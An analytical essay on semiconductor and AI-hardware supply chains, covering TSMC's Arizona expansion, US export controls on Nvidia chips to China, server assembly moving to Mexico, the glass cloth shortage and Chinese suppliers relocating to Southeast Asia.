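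Then the AI boom gave suppliers more reason to expect customers. LCY said it was finally ready to start construction, and Chang Chun, another Taiwanese company, began trial production of high-purity chemicals in Casa Grande, about an hour to the south. By then TSMC's site had more than 3,000 employees and was making chips for Apple and Blackwell AI processors for Nvidia. TSMC also makes Blackwell in Taiwan, so Arizona is an additional source.

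Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026 on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), bringing the total to $265 billion. The money is for packaging plants and for factories at 2 nanometres and below. He thought it would probably pay for four or more new plants but gave no firm schedule, which he said would depend on the market and on customers. The progress of individual plants is therefore a better measure of what TSMC has achieved than the $265 billion, which is a statement of intent.

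TSMC's first Arizona plant, which makes 4-nanometre chips, was increasing its output and contributing to the company's profits by July, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC has finished the building for the second plant, which will make 3-nanometre chips, and is installing machines. It now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. The third plant is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, and TSMC had begun preparing the site for a fourth. It scheduled the groundbreaking of a fifth phase for 4 December 2026, according to *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026).

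An overseas plant can make a profit and still earn less than it would in Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, the initial reduction would be $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. TSMC can afford this reduction. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that its gross margin was still 66.4% that quarter and its net profit was a record NT$763 billion. Customers will also bear part of the cost. People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that TSMC planned to raise prices for its most advanced processes, mainly because of the overseas expansion.

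Arizona is the largest of TSMC's overseas projects. The company is also adding a 3-nanometre factory in Japan, where its first plant is expanding production for image sensors, and building capacity in Germany to make chips for cars and industrial equipment. In October 2026 Wei said TSMC was also considering Texas and might work with Terafab, Elon Musk's chipmaking project there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). He insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

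### Chinese machines in TSMC's factories

American policy also affects which equipment TSMC uses, even in Taiwan. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that the company would use no Chinese machines on its new 2-nanometre lines, which were about to start production in Hsinchu, with further sites in Kaohsiung and Arizona. Taiwan News and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eliminates Chinese Equipment Use in 2nm Production* (2025) attribute the story to Nikkei without naming a reporter, so it should not count as Li's work.

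Nikkei's unnamed sources said TSMC was responding to a proposed US law, the Chip EQUIP Act. Under the bill, companies that receive federal subsidies or tax credits could not buy equipment from "foreign entities of concern", a term the industry takes to include Chinese toolmakers. TSMC had used etching machines from AMEC, one of China's leading toolmakers, on earlier advanced lines. It had also bought equipment from Mattson, a formerly American company that a Beijing investor acquired in 2016.

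TSMC had considered removing Chinese tools from its 3-nanometre lines about a year earlier, but those lines were already in mass production, and changing machines can reduce yields. The launch of a new process is a much better time to change suppliers because the company has to qualify every tool anyway. TSMC probably also wants the same machines at each site, so that a customer gets the same chip from Phoenix as from Hsinchu. That would explain why an American subsidy bill could affect a factory in Taiwan.

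The bill is still not law. Its House version dates from November 2025, three months after Nikkei's report, and a subcommittee sent it to the full committee on 1 September 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025). If Nikkei's sources were right, the prospect of a rule was enough to change TSMC's purchasing. The company would not discuss individual suppliers and described its policy only as managing risk and diversifying.

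TSMC probably gave up little by dropping the Chinese machines. TrendForce considers Chinese companies competitive mainly in etching, cleaning and depositing thin films, where TSMC can also buy from American and Japanese toolmakers. The Chinese companies may have lost more, namely the chance to improve by working with the most demanding foundry, as Huawei's domestic suppliers improved by working with a demanding customer. Meghan Harris, a former US official, told Nikkei that Washington should at least keep Chinese toolmakers out of American plants and control their access to critical components.

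TSMC was also reviewing its chemicals and materials in Taiwan and the United States to reduce its reliance on China. This goes further than the Senate version of the bill, which, according to Congress.wiki (2025), restricts finished equipment. It is also harder to do, because a Japanese plastic may start as a Chinese mineral, as the fluorspar example shows. YMTC had traced its own parts to avoid American ones. At its plants in China, TSMC was expected to work more closely with Chinese suppliers. It may end up using different suppliers for the same job, depending on which government has power over the factory.

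### Is a plant worth having without its supply chain?

BCG's JT Hsu told Li and Cheng that full self-reliance was "nearly impossible and unrealistic" for any country. That claim, which is central to their reporting, has held up well in Arizona. TSMC's Arizona plant needs ASML's machines from the Netherlands, and until recently companies in the United States imported most of the high-purity chemicals for advanced chips. Kuang Ming, a Taiwanese company, is the only supplier of the sulfuric acid for TSMC's most advanced production. It has no plant in Arizona and stores its acid in another supplier's warehouses there.

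But a complete national supply chain is a demanding standard, and some of the governments in the article had already rejected it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, acknowledged that no country or continent could be entirely self-sufficient. Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, proposed relying on friendly countries for what could not be produced domestically. Li and Cheng pointed out that this has risks too, since Japan restricted exports of photoresists to South Korea in 2019 although both countries are American allies.

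The article's evidence does not fully support its title. Resilience is the ability to keep going after a shock, and a country can improve it a great deal without making everything itself. Chipmakers did so with neon by finding second suppliers. Hsu himself thought it was time to build some "redundant" capacity as a buffer. Arizona provides that buffer for advanced chip production, one of the hardest steps to replace, though it still depends on foreign suppliers for many other steps.

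The buffer's value depends on the emergency. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories in Hsinchu, a working plant in Phoenix would be extremely valuable. But the main American fear is a conflict over Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, described alarm that such a conflict could cut the United States off from Taiwanese chips. It could also stop shipments of chemicals from Taiwan, and the Arizona plant would then have to rely on its stocks. Chang Chun's factory in Casa Grande may therefore do as much for American security as some of the much larger buildings in Phoenix.

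The plant is also too small to replace TSMC's production in Taiwan. Wei has said Arizona could eventually account for about 30% of the company's production at 2 nanometres and below. American customers provided 76% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so they would still need many chips from Taiwan.

Li and Cheng's economic warning has proved less accurate. They thought that if many countries built their own supply chains, the world would have far more capacity than it needed, and some plants might sit idle. Instead, demand for advanced chips has grown so quickly that TSMC can't keep up, and Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. Few people in the industry foresaw this in 2022, when sales of consumer electronics were slowing. The warning may still apply to ordinary chips, since Wei said in July 2026 that demand for many older types was "not that strong".

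Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had warned that chips would cost much more to make in the United States. He was right, but customers are willing to pay more when supply is short. A downturn will be a harder test for the Arizona plants, because TSMC will have to decide which factories to keep full and may prefer the cheaper ones in Taiwan.

Some people in Taiwan have the opposite concern, that onshoring will succeed at the island's expense. The chip industry accounts for about 15% of Taiwan's economy, and they fear it could lose its edge as TSMC and its suppliers invest abroad. C.M. Lai replied that Taiwan is short of land, electricity and, in the longer term, talent, so expanding overseas can extend its influence instead of hollowing out its economy. His company earns money from that expansion, but he is right about the constraints. President Lai Ching-te has also defended the Arizona investment,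 calling it the best model for a "non-red" supply chain, one without China (Bodeen, 2025, *Taiwan's president praises TSMC's $165 billion pledge to build semiconductor foundries*).

TSMC's building plans support the two Lais' argument for now. The company intends to build 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere. The plans are less reassuring about the long term, because the new investment in Arizona is for chips at 2 nanometres and below, the technology in which Taiwan's lead matters most.

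## Who gets AI hardware and where it is assembled

Nvidia can have its best AI chips made in Taiwan or Arizona, but it needs Washington's permission to sell them to Chinese customers. The H100 went on sale worldwide in the third quarter of 2022. After Washington imposed its first controls that year, Nvidia offered China the H800, a weaker chip that the rules still allowed. When Washington tightened the limits, Nvidia cut performance again and launched the H20 in the first half of 2024. According to Nikkei Asia, the H20 has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training AI models and a fifth of its capability for inference, which means running a trained model.

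Washington had now tightened the limits twice, so Chinese buyers had good reason to expect that the H20 would be next.

### The rush for H20s

In April 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that the Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia to ship about one million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible and ideally by the end of May. The companies had been preparing since 2024 for a US restriction on the H20, and Washington imposed one in early April by requiring an export licence. One person briefed on the matter gave the number of chips. Another source valued the orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the rule took effect.

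Dividing the value by the number gives about $12,000 a chip, which is only a rough price because the figures came from different people. If "several billion" means $3 billion to $5 billion, Nvidia delivered about 250,000 to 420,000 H20s at that price, or three to five months' supply. This estimate covers deliveries, which are easily confused with orders. TechNode (2025) wrote that the three companies had reportedly secured a million chips, but that it was unclear whether all of them had arrived.

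Other reports support the scale of the buying better than the exact numbers. In *Nvidia Faces Dilemma*, an article for The Information, Liu put Chinese orders for the H20 at $16 billion or more in the first three months of 2025. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, which fits Nikkei's description of the rush order as a year's supply. The Chinese business outlet Caijing claimed that ByteDance alone had stockpiled about $13.7 billion worth of the chips, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. That figure is harder to believe, because it would be most of what Nvidia appears to have shipped to the whole country up to the ban, and ByteDance denied the report.

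The advance warning weakened the control but did not make it useless. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba found them "very calm" after the announcement, with their plans for new data centres unchanged. But more than half of the rush order probably never arrived. The H20s were also less useful for building the most advanced models. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei that companies train many of their large models on H100s and H800s they bought earlier, and that running out of those would be a serious threat. Huawei had also stockpiled chips before the 2020 rules. A government that wants a control to take effect quickly should therefore give buyers as little notice as it can.

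KrASIA's copy of the H20 story does not list a reporter. Li's byline is also unconfirmed on Nikkei's stories about glass cloth and about suppliers in Southeast Asia.

### The rules after the ban

Nvidia's access to China changed several times over the next year and a half:

- April 2025: The licence requirement covered the H20 and AMD's MI308. Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge.
- July 2025: The Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese authorities then summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases, though they did not order them to stop, as Reuters' *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* reported.
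- December 2025: Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).
- January 2026: Washington began to review H200 applications case by case.
- July 2026: A US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
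- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.
- November 2026: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

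Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The US government had issued new export rules the day before. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, had lobbied for the sales and had resigned the previous week. Either event could be relevant, but neither has been shown to have caused the halt.

The long gap between Trump's approval and the first deliveries shows how much sales also depended on Beijing. Liu reports in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* that, after the announcement, Chinese officials asked the large internet companies in emergency meetings how many H200s they needed. China had no equivalent chip, but Beijing wanted Chinese chipmakers to grow, and every Nvidia order took business from them. When Beijing finally prepared to allow limited purchases in July 2026, it aimed to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck",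 according to analysts cited by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. Even the $2.4 billion quarter was only a fifth of the value of the 2025 rush order.

Shipment figures for China also exclude much of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Nikkei reported in 2025 that these companies were looking for ways to buy Nvidia chips abroad. Alibaba had data centres in 13 countries besides China, and ByteDance had them in Southeast Asia and Europe. James reported that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

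Nvidia's accounts are of limited help in tracing its chips. In the fiscal year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there provided less than 2%, because many customers only handle their invoices in Singapore. The 13.1% of revenue billed to China is an equally poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies can use.

### Who builds the servers

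Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers. They mount the chips on circuit boards, fit the boards into metal trays, connect the trays in a rack and test the whole system. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's AI servers.

That figure most likely counts what Taiwanese companies make in any country, because many of their factories are outside Taiwan. Mexico exported $46.9 billion worth of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). This number overstates Mexico's contribution because it includes the full price of the processors even if the Mexican plant only installs them. The processors mostly come from TSMC and account for much of an AI server's value.

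Mexico was a natural choice because Taiwanese electronics companies already had factories there. Acer opened a plant in Juárez in 1998, and Foxconn, Wistron and others followed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Rewiring North America's AI Hardware Chain* (August 2025) reported that Foxconn, Quanta and Pegatron were moving AI production lines from China to Mexico. They were counting on the North American trade agreement for access to the US market, even though Trump was threatening Mexico with a 30% tariff.

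The companies have been expanding in the United States too. Foxconn planned to spend about $33 million on land and buildings in Houston and $128 million in California, according to Taiwanese reports collected by TrendForce. Quanta already had factories in California and Tennessee, and Wistron bought land and factory space in Texas in 2024. Foxconn's planned spending on the two sites was about a thousandth of the $165 billion that TSMC planned to spend in Arizona. Foxconn's figures exclude machinery, but the gap is wide enough to show that assembly is far easier to move than chipmaking. New assembly plants are therefore weaker evidence than new chip plants that a country has become self-sufficient.

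Li has no confirmed byline on a story mainly about these assemblers. Her podcast discussion of small Japanese suppliers relates more to the materials that every server needs.

### The glass cloth shortage

Glass cloth, woven from fine glass fibres, reinforces circuit boards and chip substrates, the small boards that connect a processor to the rest of the machine. Advanced chips need a grade that barely expands when it heats up, because a substrate that warps can break the connections. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) makes almost all of the best cloth, according to a January 2026 Nikkei Asia story quoted by 9to5Mac, a website about Apple.

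Apple needed this cloth for its devices, and the AI boom brought in Nvidia, Google and Amazon as competing buyers. Apple, AMD and Nvidia sent staff to Japan to secure more, without success. According to Tom's Hardware, one of Nikkei's sources called the cloth one of the industry's biggest bottlenecks for 2026. The cloth costs very little compared with the chip it supports, but a shortage can hold up a processor worth $12,000 or more because manufacturers can't finish a chip without a substrate. Even a customer willing to pay ten times the usual price can't get any cloth if the factory is already full.

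Nittobo announced in November 2025 that it would triple its capacity for this glass, but only from early 2027, according to DIGITIMES. In April 2026, TrendForce forecast in *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) that the shortage would not ease until mid-2027. The neon shortage of 2022 was easier to manage because chipmakers could turn to other producers, whereas for glass cloth they have had to wait for Nittobo to expand or for a competitor to match its quality. The material is hard to replace despite its low price, and export controls played no part in the shortage.

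### Leaving China

Li and Cheng reported on companies' plans to move production out of China well before AI servers became a large business. Their prize-winning 2019 series covered the first wave, when US tariffs gave electronics makers a reason to look for manufacturing sites in other countries. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, summarised Nikkei's findings from that year without naming the reporters. Apple had asked its main suppliers to consider moving 15% to 30% of iPhone production, and HP and Dell were considering moving up to 30% of notebook production. According to the summary, more than 50 multinationals had "shifted" production, but many of its examples were still plans or trials.

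Cheng and Li (2020), in *Inside the US campaign to cut China out*, described a visit by officials from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, to a key Apple supplier in Taipei. Earlier visits had been courtesy calls, but this time the officials asked why the company was not moving more of its production out of China, and faster. People at the meeting found it "serious and unsettling", according to a longer extract published by 9to5Mac.

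One anonymous account of a meeting isn't enough to establish how widely American officials applied this pressure. But it is evidence of a motive that can't be seen in trade figures, because shipments would look the same whether a supplier moved a production line in 2021 in response to a tariff, a customer or a diplomat.

Nikkei Asia's cover project *Taiwan* (2023) found that technology companies feared a war but were struggling to leave the island. Taiwan, China and the United States had become more dependent on one another even as the prospect of conflict grew. Nikkei's summary of the project names no reporter. The project's finding still holds for AI hardware. Server assembly has spread to Mexico and Texas, but the companies running it and most of the advanced chips are still Taiwanese.

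### Chinese suppliers follow their customers

Google was one of the first global technology companies to ask its suppliers for factories outside China. Taiwanese assemblers gained an advantage by helping it move, but by 2024 they were losing some of it to Chinese companies. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese tech suppliers to establish supply chains in Vietnam and Thailand* reported that Google had asked Goertek, a Chinese company, to build its next Pixel watch in Vietnam. Taiwanese companies had assembled all previous Pixel watches. BYD, a Chinese company that makes iPads for Apple, was bidding to build Pixel phones in Southeast Asia.

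Choosing Goertek was an ordinary business decision for Google because the company could offer a factory outside China, good quality and a competitive price. Nikkei's analysis of Apple's supplier list found that 13 of its 35 suppliers in Vietnam, or 37%, were Chinese. Lai Ming-Kuen, a general manager at Acter, a Taiwanese factory builder that had recently expanded into Malaysia and Thailand, said many smaller Chinese suppliers were following customers such as BYD and Luxshare and escaping a weak economy at home.

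A country can therefore gain factories without much reducing its customers' dependence on China. Vietnam and Thailand are attractive partly because they are close enough to China for companies to ship in components and assemble them locally. If Beijing stopped exports of an essential component, a Vietnamese assembly line would have to close once its stock ran out. Moving assembly can still avoid a US tariff on Chinese goods, and a lockdown in one Chinese city no longer stops final assembly. But when the new factory also belongs to a Chinese company, the American customer still relies on a supplier that either government could restrict.

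Apple's supplier list shows growth in both Vietnam and China. The number of its suppliers with operations in Vietnam rose 40% to 35 in fiscal 2023, according to KrASIA's *Apple moves closer to China despite supply chain shifts*, another republished Nikkei analysis. The number of Chinese companies among its top suppliers also rose, from 48 to 52, and its suppliers' sites in China increased by 10 to 286. About 84% of the 187 companies on the list had facilities in China. These counts treat large and small factories alike, so they don't measure how much production each country had, but they are hard to reconcile with claims of an exodus from China.

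Kristy Tsun-Tzu Hsu, who directs a Taipei research centre on Southeast Asia, warned in the 2024 article that Washington was starting to notice the Chinese suppliers there and might respond if the region's trade surplus kept growing. In 2025 the United States imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on many countries, including a 19% rate on Thailand. Her warning was sound, although the tariffs were far broader than a response to Chinese factories. The tariffs also changed where server makers buy parts. Hsiao reports in *Taiwanese server supply chains in Mexico pivot to ASEAN* that Taiwanese plants in Mexico have since been buying more components from Southeast Asia.

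Thailand has gained most visibly in printed circuit boards, which connect the components in nearly every electronic device. Nikkei Asia's *Thailand carves out a less-glamorous AI niche* reported in 2025 that nearly 60 Chinese and Taiwanese board makers had set up there in less than three years. One was China's Victory Giant, Nvidia's leading supplier of boards for AI servers, which was preparing its second Thai plant less than a year after buying its first. The tariff had little direct effect on Thai boards because manufacturers shipped them to Vietnam, India and elsewhere for assembly into finished products.

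In 2024, the head of Taiwan's circuit board association warned that companies were building more capacity than customers needed and would have to cut prices. A year later, he was right about part of the industry. Companies that had built before finding customers were competing fiercely for work. Many newcomers had only one or two production lines. Companies that arrived with orders for AI hardware were busy, and Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese supplier of boards for Nvidia's networking equipment, was running its Thai factory at full capacity.

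Production in Thailand was also expensive. A Chinese executive put personnel costs at about three times those in China, after allowing for efficiency and relocation incentives. Pay for experienced production managers had doubled in two to three years. The factories still imported most of their equipment and materials, including all high-end materials. One industry veteran compared Thailand to China 20 or 30 years earlier, when China's technology supply chain was just beginning. China eventually learned to make many of the parts it had imported. Thailand may do the same, but Chinese companies will own many of the factories where this happens.
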